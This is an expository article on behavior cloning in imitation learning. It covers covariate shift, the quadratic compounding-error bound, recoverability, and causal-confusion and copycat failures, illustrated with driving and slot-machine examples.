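# Compounding errors and covariate shift when a cloned policy leaves its human data

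## How a machine learns to act by copying people

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to do a task from recordings of someone who already does it well. It is useful because many people can drive a car or tie a knot, but hardly any of them could write down what they do as instructions for a computer. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, opens with this point.

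The simplest such method is behavior cloning, which trains a machine to predict what a person did from what the person saw. It dates from the 1980s and is still widely used. Robot-control models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA learn their actions this way, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. The best-known weakness of behavior cloning arises because, unlike in most prediction problems, the machine acts on its predictions and so changes what it has to predict next.

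### A car that steers from camera images

Suppose a car has a camera behind the windshield and a computer that can turn the steering wheel. Time is divided into steps. The *state* at step t, $s_t$, is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as the car's position and speed, the grip of its tires, and a truck hidden around the bend. The *observation*, $o_t$, is the single image from the camera, which leaves out much of the state. The *action*, $a_t$, is the steering command. The car then moves, the state changes, and the camera takes a new image.

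A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Probabilities are more general, and they suit human data because a driver does not turn the wheel by the same amount every time on the same bend. A policy may use the whole history of images and actions, which matters for a car because a single image doesn't show its speed. For simplicity, most of the theory assumes that the policy has the full state, and writes $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. For the camera car, the observation $o$ replaces $s$, and some information about the state is missing.

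The *demonstrator* is whoever or whatever provides the behavior to copy (many papers say "expert"). Here it is a person driving while a computer logs images and steering, but a scripted program or another trained policy can also be the demonstrator (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The demonstrator's policy is denoted $\pi^*$. For a human driver, $\pi^*$ is an idealization that nobody has written down. It represents how that person would steer in each state, and the recordings are samples from it.

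A *rollout* is one run of a policy in its environment. At each step, the policy chooses an action based on the current state, and the environment moves to the next state. The number of steps in the task is the *horizon* $T$. Even a short task can have a long horizon. A car that makes a steering decision for each of the 25 images it processes per second has a horizon of 1,500 steps for a one-minute drive.

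During a rollout, the policy's own actions help determine every image after the first. If the car steers slightly too far left at step 10, the image at step 11 is taken from slightly too far left. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) call this a closed loop in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning. The recordings also came from a closed loop, but in that one the human's actions helped determine the images.

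### Behavior cloning

For training, the recorded drives come down to a list of N pairs, each holding one situation and the action that the demonstrator took in it. The order in which the pairs occurred usually drops out at this point. Behavior cloning then searches a class of policies $\Pi$ (for instance, every setting of the weights in a given network) for the one that best predicts the recorded actions. In the form that Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) give in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, the objective is

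$$\hat{\pi} \in \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The quantity inside the sum, with its minus sign, is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action the person took. Suppose the person steered gently left. The loss for that frame is about 0.22 if the policy gave "gently left" a probability of 0.8, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Because confident mistakes add so much loss, a policy keeps its loss low by roughly matching its probabilities to how often the demonstrator chooses each action. With unlimited data and a flexible enough class of policies, the policy that minimizes the loss matches $\pi^*$ on the states that the demonstrator visits.

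When the action is a continuous number such as a steering angle, a common alternative is squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted and recorded angles. If half the drivers in the data go left at a fork and half go right, the prediction with the least squared error is the average, straight ahead into the divider, a path no driver took. A policy that assigns probabilities to many separate steering directions can represent both options, though it still has to choose one.

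That case matters for large collections of human data. Zhu points out that a policy cloned from many people's recordings approximates the mixture of their behaviors. This mixture may not resemble any one person's behavior.

The training loss sums only over the recorded pairs of observations and actions. Two policies that output the same action on every recorded frame therefore get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. In situations unlike the recordings, a cloned policy's behavior comes from how the network happens to generalize.

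### What a low test error promises

Ordinary supervised learning has the same gap, but it usually causes little trouble. For example, the developers of a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs train it on some of their photographs and count its mistakes on the rest. If the program gets 100 wrong out of 10,000, they can expect an error rate close to 1% on future photographs, and they can calculate the uncertainty in that figure with elementary statistics.

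The inference rests on the assumption that the training examples, the held-back examples and the future ones are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are all separate draws from the same source. The program might do anything at all on strange photographs, but they have little effect on the average as long as they are rare in that source. The 1% applies only to this program on examples from that source, so it can't be used to predict how the program would do on X-rays.

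Consecutive frames of a drive already strain the "independent" half of the assumption, because each frame looks much like the last. Collecting more drives eases that problem. The "identically distributed" half fails in a way that more of the same data does not repair, and a little notation makes the failure exact. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi$ for the distribution of states that a car meets, averaged over the T steps, when policy $\pi$ does the steering. When the human steers, the distribution is $d_{\pi^*}$. Behavior cloning trains and tests on samples from $d_{\pi^*}$. What its developers can measure on held-back recordings is the *per-step error*,

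$$\epsilon = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\Pr(\pi \text{ departs from } \pi^* \text{ in } s)\big],$$

the average probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, in situations that the demonstrator visited. (This version treats the demonstrator as having one fixed action for each state.) What the passengers care about is how the whole drive goes. Give each step a cost between 0 and 1, say 1 for every step that the car spends off the road. The expected total cost of a rollout is then

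$$J(\pi) = T \cdot \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}\big[C_\pi(s)\big],$$

where $C_\pi(s)$ is the expected cost of the action that $\pi$ takes in state $s$.

The subscripts show that the error $\epsilon$ is an average over the demonstrator's states, while the cost $J$ is an average over the policy's own. If $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, the two distributions are the same and the problem disappears. For any real cloned policy, they differ by an amount that depends on the policy's mistakes. In machine learning, *covariate shift* is the general name for a mismatch between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Osa and colleagues describe imitation learning as a case of it, since recording a demonstrator in every possible situation would usually be too expensive.

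Training directly on $d_\pi$ is difficult. Ross and colleagues explain that nobody can compute this distribution when the dynamics of the world are complicated and unknown, so one can only sample it by running the policy. It also changes whenever training changes the policy, which the theory of i.i.d. learning does not allow for. And a fixed set of recordings contains the human's actions only for the states the human visited.

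### How ALVINN ran into the problem

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van. In the paper *ALVINN*, he reported training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, rather than on a person's driving. For each picture, the target was the curve that would bring the van back to the center of the road seven meters ahead. The network chose among 45 steering directions, and on new simulated pictures its choice was within two steps of the correct one about 90% of the time. It then drove the real van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

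Synthetic pictures helped because the generator placed the van at many positions and angles relative to the road, so the training set included many off-center views paired with the right correction. A human driver supplies very few of these. Before he switched to live driving, Pomerleau warned in the same paper that a network trained that way would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

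Pomerleau made the switch soon afterwards. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how a person drove the van at about four miles an hour for about five minutes while the network trained on the current camera image as input and the person's steering direction as target. This was pure behavior cloning, and it had the problem he had predicted. Because the person kept to the middle of the road, the recordings did not show how to steer back when the van drifted toward the edge, as it sometimes would with the network driving. A long straight stretch near the end of training also gave the network so many nearly identical images that it lost what it had learned about curves. Pomerleau attributed both problems to training data that did not represent the full task. He created the missing views by shifting and rotating each camera image in software. With this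 change, ALVINN networks drove for up to half a mile on several kinds of road and could run at the van's top speed of 20 miles an hour.

A more skillful driver makes fewer mistakes, so a policy trained on the recording has fewer examples of how to recover from them.

ALVINN also had trouble with shifts that its own steering had not caused. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that trained on gently curving synthetic roads and then had trouble at a sharp bend. Another network learned to drive on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, and swerved from side to side when it drove the same road in the opposite direction. It had been steering largely by the ditch, which was now on the left. Training on more varied roads would fix both failures. Drift is harder to fix, because even many hours of competent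 driving on all kinds of roads would contain few frames from a car that is halfway onto the shoulder.

### Video without recorded actions

Behavior cloning needs an action paired with each observation, but most recordings of people lack action labels. A dashcam video, for example, shows the car turning but doesn't give the steering angle. Because there is far more video like this than logged demonstrations, researchers have looked for ways to fill in the missing actions.

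An *inverse dynamics model* is a network that infers which action was taken between video frames. In its simplest form it estimates $p(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1})$: if the scene in a driving video slides left from one frame to the next, the car was probably turning right. Researchers train the model on a small set of recordings that include actions, use it to label a much larger collection of video, and then run ordinary behavior cloning on the result. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, explain that a small labeled set can suffice because the inverse model can look at later frames. It only has to work out what the person did, while a policy has to predict what the person is about to do. Morin and colleagues add that the correct inverse model is often simpler and less random than the demonstrator's policy. The labels are still guesses, and *Robotic Video World Models*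 (2026), a survey, warns that inverse dynamics models generalize poorly beyond their training data.

The other is to learn *latent actions*, codes for what changed between two frames, which need no action labels at the start. Two networks train together on raw video. The first, $h$, turns a pair of frames into a short code, $z_t = h(o_t, o_{t+1})$. The second, $f$, rebuilds the later frame from the earlier one and the code, so training minimizes the average of $\lVert o_{t+1} - f(o_t, z_t) \rVert^2$. The code must be small because otherwise the first network could copy the later frame into it, as *Self-Supervised Latent Action-Conditioned World Modeling for Time Series* (2026) explains. Many systems prevent this by restricting the codes to a fixed list. On driving video, one code might mean roughly "veer left", although the loss doesn't tie it to a steering wheel. A policy then learns to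 predict the code from the current frame alone, and a decoder trained on a small labeled set translates codes into real commands. Morin and colleagues present these as three successive stages, whereas *ELA* (2026) trains the inverse model, the policy and the decoder jointly, which lets the real actions shape the codes.

Both routes end with a policy that imitates what people did, in frames that people filmed. Baker and colleagues describe the aim as modeling the distribution of human behavior. Training rewards agreement with people only on the frames in the data. The further claim that the policy will keep to the sort of thing a person might do, even in situations no video shows, therefore depends on how the policy behaves once it leaves those frames.

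## How small errors carry a cloned policy into unfamiliar states

A cloned policy's own mistakes can take it into states missing from its recorded data, as when ALVINN's van drifted toward the edge of the road. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, explains why one such mistake makes the next more likely. Training optimizes a policy's average performance on familiar images, so it errs more often on the unfamiliar ones that follow a steering mistake, and each further error leads to images that are less familiar still. In a video-game version of the task, the policy did about as well on held-out recordings as on its training data, but the car still drove off the road.

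### The states that a policy brings about

The distribution $d_\pi$ from the previous section is an average over a whole drive, but the proofs below need a separate distribution for each step. Ross and colleagues write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step t when $\pi$ has chosen the actions at steps 1 to t − 1. At step 1 the policy has not acted yet, so $d_\pi^1$ is just the distribution of starting states, the same for every policy. After that,

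$$d_\pi^{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s} d_\pi^t(s) \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The policy enters the formula again at every step, so the distribution at step 100 depends on 99 rounds of its choices. At 25 images per second, a steering bias too small to notice in any one frame can put the car somewhere quite different after four seconds.

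With this notation it is easier to keep apart some things that people often lump together as "distribution shift".

Sometimes the mismatch exists before the policy acts. When ALVINN drove its dirt road in the opposite direction, the ditch was on the other side from where it had been in the recordings, so the images would have been unfamiliar from the start, even with a human driving.

On a familiar road, the policy $\pi$ and the demonstrator $\pi^*$ start from the same distribution of states, $d_\pi^1 = d_{\pi^*}^1$. Their distributions differ from step 2 onward only because they act differently. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls this feedback-driven covariate shift. Recording more hours of careful driving does little to reduce it.

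Covariate shift can lead to compounding error, in which the total penalty grows faster than the number of steps because early mistakes make later ones more likely or more heavily penalized. Covariate shift can also occur without compounding error. For example, a policy that keeps the car ten centimeters to the left of where the human drove sees slightly different images for the whole trip, but it may steer well on all of them. If the car ends up in a ditch, however, it keeps incurring penalties whatever the policy does next.

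### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the compounding can get. Suppose that a policy has per-step error ε on the demonstrator's states and that no step costs more than 1. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

The argument is short if the demonstrator has one fixed action for each state. Suppose two identical cars start at the same point and meet the same wind and traffic, one driven by $\pi$ and the other by $\pi^*$. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ choose different actions in the states that the demonstrator visits at step $t$. Since $\epsilon$ is the average of these probabilities over the $T$ steps, they add up to $T\epsilon$.

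As long as both drivers have chosen the same actions, both cars are in the same place. So when $\pi$ makes its first mistake, it is still in a state that the demonstrator visits, and the chance that this first mistake comes at step t is at most $\epsilon_t$. What happens next could be anything, and the proof simply allows for the worst: from step t to the end, every step costs the full 1. There are T − t + 1 of those steps. Therefore

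$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \;=\; T^2 \epsilon.$$

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. If the error is the same at every step, the middle expression equals εT(T + 1)/2, about half the final bound.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to demonstrators who vary their actions, as real people do. It replaces the probability of a mistake with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the human goes left half the time and the policy goes left 60% of the time, the distance is 0.1. The paper also writes the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, since the total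 loss over a rollout of T steps can't exceed T. The theorem therefore guarantees little on a long task. For a one-minute drive with 1,500 decisions, the bound rules out nothing unless the per-step error is below about 0.07%.

The quadratic growth also depends on how the task penalizes mistakes. *Efficient Reductions* applies a penalty at every step, which suits a car that should stay on the road. In many robot tasks, only the final outcome matters, such as whether the shirt ended up folded. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to tasks penalized only at the last step. A first mistake then adds a penalty of at most 1 no matter when it happens, so the total is at most Tε.

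### A task that reaches the bound

Nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions, because it is exact for some tasks. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard example called CLIFF, in which a path runs along a cliff. At each step, one action continues along the path and another goes over the edge, with no way back up. The demonstrator never falls. The cloned policy copies the demonstrator except at the first step, where it goes over the edge with probability Tε. Averaged over all T steps, its per-step error is ε, as the theorem requires. If it falls, it incurs a cost of 1 at every step, so its expected cost is Tε × T, or T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the policy has a 10% chance of falling at the first step and spends an expected 10 steps at the bottom of the cliff.

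Ross and Bagnell's example has the same form. Its expected cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε, because the policy either does as well as the demonstrator or incurs the maximum cost at every step.

"Worst case" here therefore means that we may choose both the task and where the policy's few mistakes fall to make the outcome as bad as possible, as long as the mistakes average out to ε. The example proves that such a combination exists, but it is not evidence that ordinary tasks look like this or that training would put all of a policy's mistakes at the edge of a cliff on step 1. Spencer and colleagues point out that practitioners have often found behavior cloning effective.

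### One mistake in a thousand

Evenly spread mistakes are more realistic, and they still do a lot of damage if the policy can't recover. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\epsilon = 0.001$ at every step while it is on course, and never recovers after an error. The chance that it is off course at step $t$ is $1 - (1-\epsilon)^t$, and summing this over all steps gives the expected number of steps off course. For comparison, a second policy errs just as often but loses only three steps each time.

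| Steps in the task | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, three per mistake | Smaller of T and T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 30 | 10,000 |

Both policies would agree with the demonstrator on 99.9% of held-out frames. Over 100 steps, few people would notice the difference between them. Over 1,000 steps, which is 40 seconds of driving, the policy that can't recover spends more than a third of its time off course. Making the task ten times longer increases that policy's total time off course 75-fold. The growth slows on much longer tasks because nearly every rollout has already gone wrong. Time off course therefore grows quadratically only when the task is short compared with 1/ε, the typical number of steps before the first mistake.

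A policy can also recover by luck. *Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), describes a game in which a learner sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons. In the first round, the correct button matches the picture. In later rounds, a 0 means repeating the previous correct answer and a 1 means switching. Suppose the learner knows this rule but must rely on its own last press to infer the previous correct answer. After one slip, following the rule leads it to press the wrong button every round until a second slip corrects the error. The demonstrator never slipped, so the recordings contain no examples of recovery. Ross and colleagues quote a formula by Kääriäinen for a sequence task that behaves this way. With an error rate of ε = 0.001, it gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 rounds and 284 in 1,000.

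### Recoverability

The two policies in the table differ only in what a mistake costs them. *Recoverability*, u, puts a number on this: it is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Write $Q_k^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ for the expected cost of k steps that begin with action $a$ in state $s$ and leave the rest to the demonstrator. Then u is a number such that

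$$Q_{T-t+1}^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q_{T-t+1}^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*) \le u$$

for every step t, every action a, and every state s that the policy can reach at that step. For a task in which any mistake costs three steps, u = 3. Ross and colleagues proved that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_\pi, \qquad \epsilon_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\big[\Pr(\pi \text{ departs from } \pi^* \text{ in } s)\big].$$

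To see why, suppose the policy drives the first t steps and then hands control to the demonstrator. The cost of the drive is J(π*) if the handover comes before step 1 and J(π) if it never comes. Moving the handover one step later gives the policy one more action, in a state it reached by itself. If that action matches the demonstrator's, the cost stays the same, and otherwise it rises by at most u. Getting from J(π*) to J(π) takes T such moves, which together add at most uTε_π.

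With u = 3, an error of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 3, as in the table. But this error is $\epsilon_\pi$, and held-back recordings give only ε. The two can differ widely. On a road where a competent driver could have steered back at any time, the policy that never recovers has an ε of 0.001 over 1,000 steps but an $\epsilon_\pi$ of about 0.37, because every step off course is another wrong decision. Even specialists can swap the two, as Spencer and colleagues do when they restate the quadratic theorem with the error on the policy's own states. That version is also true, but someone who has only recordings cannot use it.

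So a small u is not enough to keep a cloned policy safe. Swamy and colleagues show this with a second example, LOOP, where the aim is to stay in one state. A policy that slips out of that state can return with one correct action, so u = 1. However, the demonstrator never visits the state the policy slips into, and without data there the policy may choose wrongly until the task ends. Recoverability describes the task and the demonstrator, not whether the policy has learned to recover. In the doctoral thesis *Efficient Interactive Learning*, Swamy (2026) still gives this as a reason to let learners act during training, so that they can sample the states their own errors lead to.

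Spencer and colleagues found a condition that connects the two errors. If the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator does, then $\epsilon_\pi$ is at most Cε, and the policy falls short of the demonstrator by at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With C = 10, u = 3, ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the policy loses at most 30 steps, compared with a quadratic bound of 1,000. A demonstrator who wanders a little helps keep C small. If the policy can reach a state that the demonstrator never visits, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound applies.

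### A cliff edge, a bobsled run and a wrong click

On the cliff, u is as large as the task is long, because the demonstrator can't climb back up either, so advice after the fall doesn't help. Swamy and colleagues proved that in some such tasks, a learner with error rate κ falls short of the demonstrator by on the order of κT², even if the demonstrator can name the correct action in every state. For this shortfall to grow only linearly, the learner's error rate would have to shrink in proportion to 1/T, which is demanding for an hour of driving. The same policy looks less bad if a fall counts only once, as a failed attempt. With ε = 0.001 at every step, it falls in 9.5% of 100-step attempts and 63% of 1,000-step attempts.

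On a bobsled run, by contrast, the curved walls push the sled back toward the middle, so a wrong turn has only a brief effect, whoever is steering. For tasks like this, Ross and colleagues estimate that u is on the order of $1/(1-e^{-\delta})$ if the effect of a disturbance decays exponentially at a rate δ per step under the demonstrator's policy. That comes to about 2 if the effect halves at each step, and about 100 if it shrinks by 1%. Bagnell suggests reading the T in the quadratic bound as an effective horizon, meaning how long any one mistake can propagate, which is short on a bobsled run even if the run itself is long.

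A flat road may have the same u as the bobsled run, since a good driver gets back to the middle just as fast. But a cloned policy has to know how to steer back on the road, whereas the walls of the bobsled run guide it back without any skill on its part and keep it in states that the recordings cover.

Irreversibility is a poor guide to u, which measures the cost of a mistake. Suppose a policy trained on recordings of office work clicks "delete permanently" on the wrong folder. The task is another cliff if every remaining step needs that folder. But if the folder held old drafts that nobody wanted, the mistake adds almost no cost, even though nobody can undo it. A reversible mistake can also have a high cost. A driver can undo a wrong turn onto a highway, but doing so may take twenty minutes.

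The wrong click also shows a limit of the framework, which caps the loss at each step at 1. If 1 stands for a wasted step, destroying a company's accounts can count for no more than wasting the rest of the session. The theorem still applies if 1 stands for the worst thing that can happen in a single step, but then an expected loss of 0.3 no longer seems small.

### Can a better learner avoid quadratic growth?

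The cliff example starts from a policy that already makes mistakes, so it doesn't show whether a sensible learner would end up with such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues observed that on the example in *Efficient Reductions*, behavior cloning copies the demonstrator perfectly after a single recording. They asked how well the best possible learning method can do on the worst task with |S| states, given N recorded rollouts.

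When a demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, behavior cloning loses at most about |S|T²/N on average, up to a constant factor, where |S| is the number of states, T is the number of steps in the task, and N is the number of recordings. The clone copies every recorded action, so it can only go wrong in states that are missing from the recordings. A state that the demonstrator visits with probability p at a given step is absent from all N recordings with probability $(1-p)^N$, so it adds $p(1-p)^N$ to the expected error. This is never more than about 0.37/N, because a common state is unlikely to be missing and a rare one adds little error even if it is. Summing over the states gives an error ε of order |S|/N, which the quadratic bound multiplies by T². Under this guarantee, a task that is twice as long needs four times as many recordings to keep the same bound on the loss.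 For demonstrators who vary their actions, a learner that matches the recorded frequencies does nearly as well, with an extra factor of log N in the bound.

No method can do better in the worst case. To prove this, Rajaraman and colleagues built a task with one common state and many rare ones, each of which appears with probability 1/(N + 1) per step, where N is the number of recordings. On average, more than a third of the rare states will be missing from the recordings of any given step. The demonstrator's action always leads to a fresh draw from the same set of states, and every other action leads to a dead end with no reward. The learner has to guess in a rare state it has never seen, and if it guesses wrong, it earns nothing for the rest of the task.

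Letting the learner ask the demonstrator for the correct action in each state it reaches, over N rollouts, doesn't change this rate. If the learner ignores the answer, it lands in the dead end and learns nothing more from that rollout. If it follows the answer, it collects the same data as a recording of the demonstrator. Live correction helps when mistakes are recoverable, but in this task the learner can't recover from a mistake at any step, so u is about T and the usually linear bound uTε_π is also quadratic.

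Knowing how the world responds to actions does help, even on a cliff. A learner with the exact transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, such as from a perfect simulator, can work out where its choices would lead. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method that copies the demonstrator in every state that appears in half of the recordings. In the remaining states, it picks actions to match how often the demonstrator passes through various situations in the other half. With a deterministic demonstrator, the method's loss is at most about |S|T^{3/2}/N, which for 1,000 steps is smaller than the quadratic rate by a factor of about 32. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, then showed that a computer can run the method efficiently and that no other method can improve on the power 3/2. Without interaction,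 a learner can beat quadratic growth in these worst cases if it knows the dynamics, but not from recordings alone.

These results assume a finite list of states, a demonstrator who may follow a different rule at every step, and that knowing the right action in one state doesn't help predict it in another. Under other assumptions, the gap between the policy's performance and the demonstrator's can stop growing with the length of the task, and in continuous control it can grow exponentially. Images from a car's camera almost never repeat exactly, so the number of states, |S|, is enormous and the guarantee for behavior cloning is too weak to be useful. When a cloned policy acts correctly on a new frame, it does so because the frame resembles the recordings in some way.

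## Why a cloned policy can mistake its own past actions for evidence

Some resemblances between a new frame and the recordings can mislead the policy. Behavior cloning favors any feature of the recorded frames that predicts the demonstrator's action, even one that the action itself produced. Such a feature may be a reliable predictor while the demonstrator is in control but useless once the policy takes over.

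### A brake light on the dashboard

The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered.

Drivers usually hold the brake for many frames at a time, so in the recordings a lit brake indicator nearly always goes with braking. The indicator is also much easier to detect than a pedestrian. A network whose input includes the dashboard can therefore get a low loss by braking whenever the light is on. But on the road the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that relies on it never starts to slow the car down. The network without the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.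 This failure is called *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it.

The car was a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also ran tests on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained two versions of each policy on the same demonstrations and showed one version the previous action as well. In the games, this appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The previous action was the demonstrator's during training and the policy's own during a rollout. Every policy reached almost zero error on held-out recordings, but the policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to score as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, showing the previous action lowered the policy's error on held-out recordings but also lowered its score in the game.

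### Cars that stop and never start again

De Haan and colleagues added the misleading number themselves. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that an ordinary history of observations can mislead a policy in the same way, because two consecutive frames are often enough to infer the demonstrator's last action.

Suppose a one-minute recording of 1,500 frames starts with a car waiting at a red light and ends with it driving down the road. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the human on every frame except the one where the human first presses the accelerator. Its per-step error is 1/1,500, or about 0.07%, which would look very good in a held-out test. When this policy drives, the car never leaves the light. This is consistent with the quadratic bound T²ε, which equals 1,500 here, the number of frames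 in the whole drive.

Wen and colleagues call this the *copycat problem*. They expected it wherever a demonstrator's actions change slowly and the policy can recover past actions from what it sees. They cloned policies for six simulated robots, hiding the robots' velocities and showing each policy its last two observations, and trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six robots, the network predicted the cloned policies' actions more accurately than the demonstrator's, and on a one-legged hopping robot the squared error was about eight times smaller. The more predictable a policy's actions were, the worse it tended to perform. Some policies cloned for a running robot never moved it. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that this is not overfitting, because the loss is low on held-out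 recordings too, so a bigger test set would not expose the problem.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks to drive simulated cars from a camera image and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so a speed of zero strongly predicts no throttle. Some of the cars therefore never set off again once they had stopped, which Codevilla and colleagues called the *inertia problem*.

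More training data made the problem worse. On empty roads in an unfamiliar town with new weather, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips, while one trained on 100 hours completed 55%. The share of trips that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. The extra hours had added many more frames of waiting but little variety. According to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), traffic can help because the movement of other vehicles can prompt a stalled car to set off.

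### Why history lowers the test error and worsens the driving

De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's recent path as an input. Adding the path improved predictions on held-out recordings, lowering perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts) from 0.99 to 0.83. But the policy that used the path had about twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4) and needed more than twice as many human interventions.

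Both results have the same explanation. In a recording, the previous action is informative because a person chose it while watching the road. A driver who was braking a moment ago had a reason to brake, and that reason probably still applies. In a rollout, the policy chose the previous action, so it adds no information about the road beyond what the policy's earlier inputs already contained. The network still gives it the same weight, so one mistaken tap on the brake leads to more braking. Leaving past actions out of the inputs isn't enough to prevent this. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that policies commonly learn to recover them from the images.

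Not all newer policies repeat themselves. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found copycat behavior in policies that predict a single best action. But in diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, they found that successive actions were less closely related than in the human demonstrations. Adding history still made the diffusion policies less successful, so repetition can't be the only way history misleads a policy.

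In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a robot that fumbles a few times soon has a history unlike any in the recordings. They tested a real two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory, and giving it the full history made it less successful on two. When moving handfuls of marshmallows to a bowl, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper.

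Another experiment tested an apparently ideal remedy in simulation. The policy had to type a password, and it was trained to report how many buttons it had pressed so far, which is exactly what it needs to remember. Its reports became more accurate on held-out demonstrations, but on its own rollouts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. This is fairly strong evidence that a better training target can't replace recordings of the situations the policy gets itself into.

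### When the demonstrator knows something the policy can't see

In the brake-light example, the pedestrian is visible, so a policy that ignores the light can drive well. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe a harder case, where even a policy that predicts the demonstrator perfectly goes wrong.

Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the correct box. A model trained on recordings that omit this knowledge correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always holds the prize. If the model then picks box 1 at random, it predicts with certainty that box 1 holds the prize, because the demonstrator opened box 1 only when the prize was there. The true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

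The second example shows how this mistake can build up over time. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The demonstrator knows which machine is good and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator knows all these probabilities but not which machine is good, so it starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the good one. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing.

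If the imitator treats its own choice like one of the demonstrator's, the weight for machine 3 is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03. Those factors are the starting probability, the chance that the demonstrator would play machine 3 if it were the good one, and the chance that a good machine pays nothing. Each of the other machines gets 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The probability that machine 3 is the good one therefore rises from 20% to 0.03/0.09, or 33%, even though it paid nothing.

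The middle factor is wrong because it treats the imitator's guess as an informed person's choice, which would be evidence about machine 3. Without that factor, the weights are 0.05 for machine 3 and 0.15 for each of the others, and the probability falls to 0.05/0.65, or about 8%.

| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Probability that it is the good one, own choices counted as evidence | Own choices not counted |
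|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

In the middle column, each play of machine 3 multiplies its odds against any other machine by six, and a loss divides them by only three, so each losing play doubles the odds.

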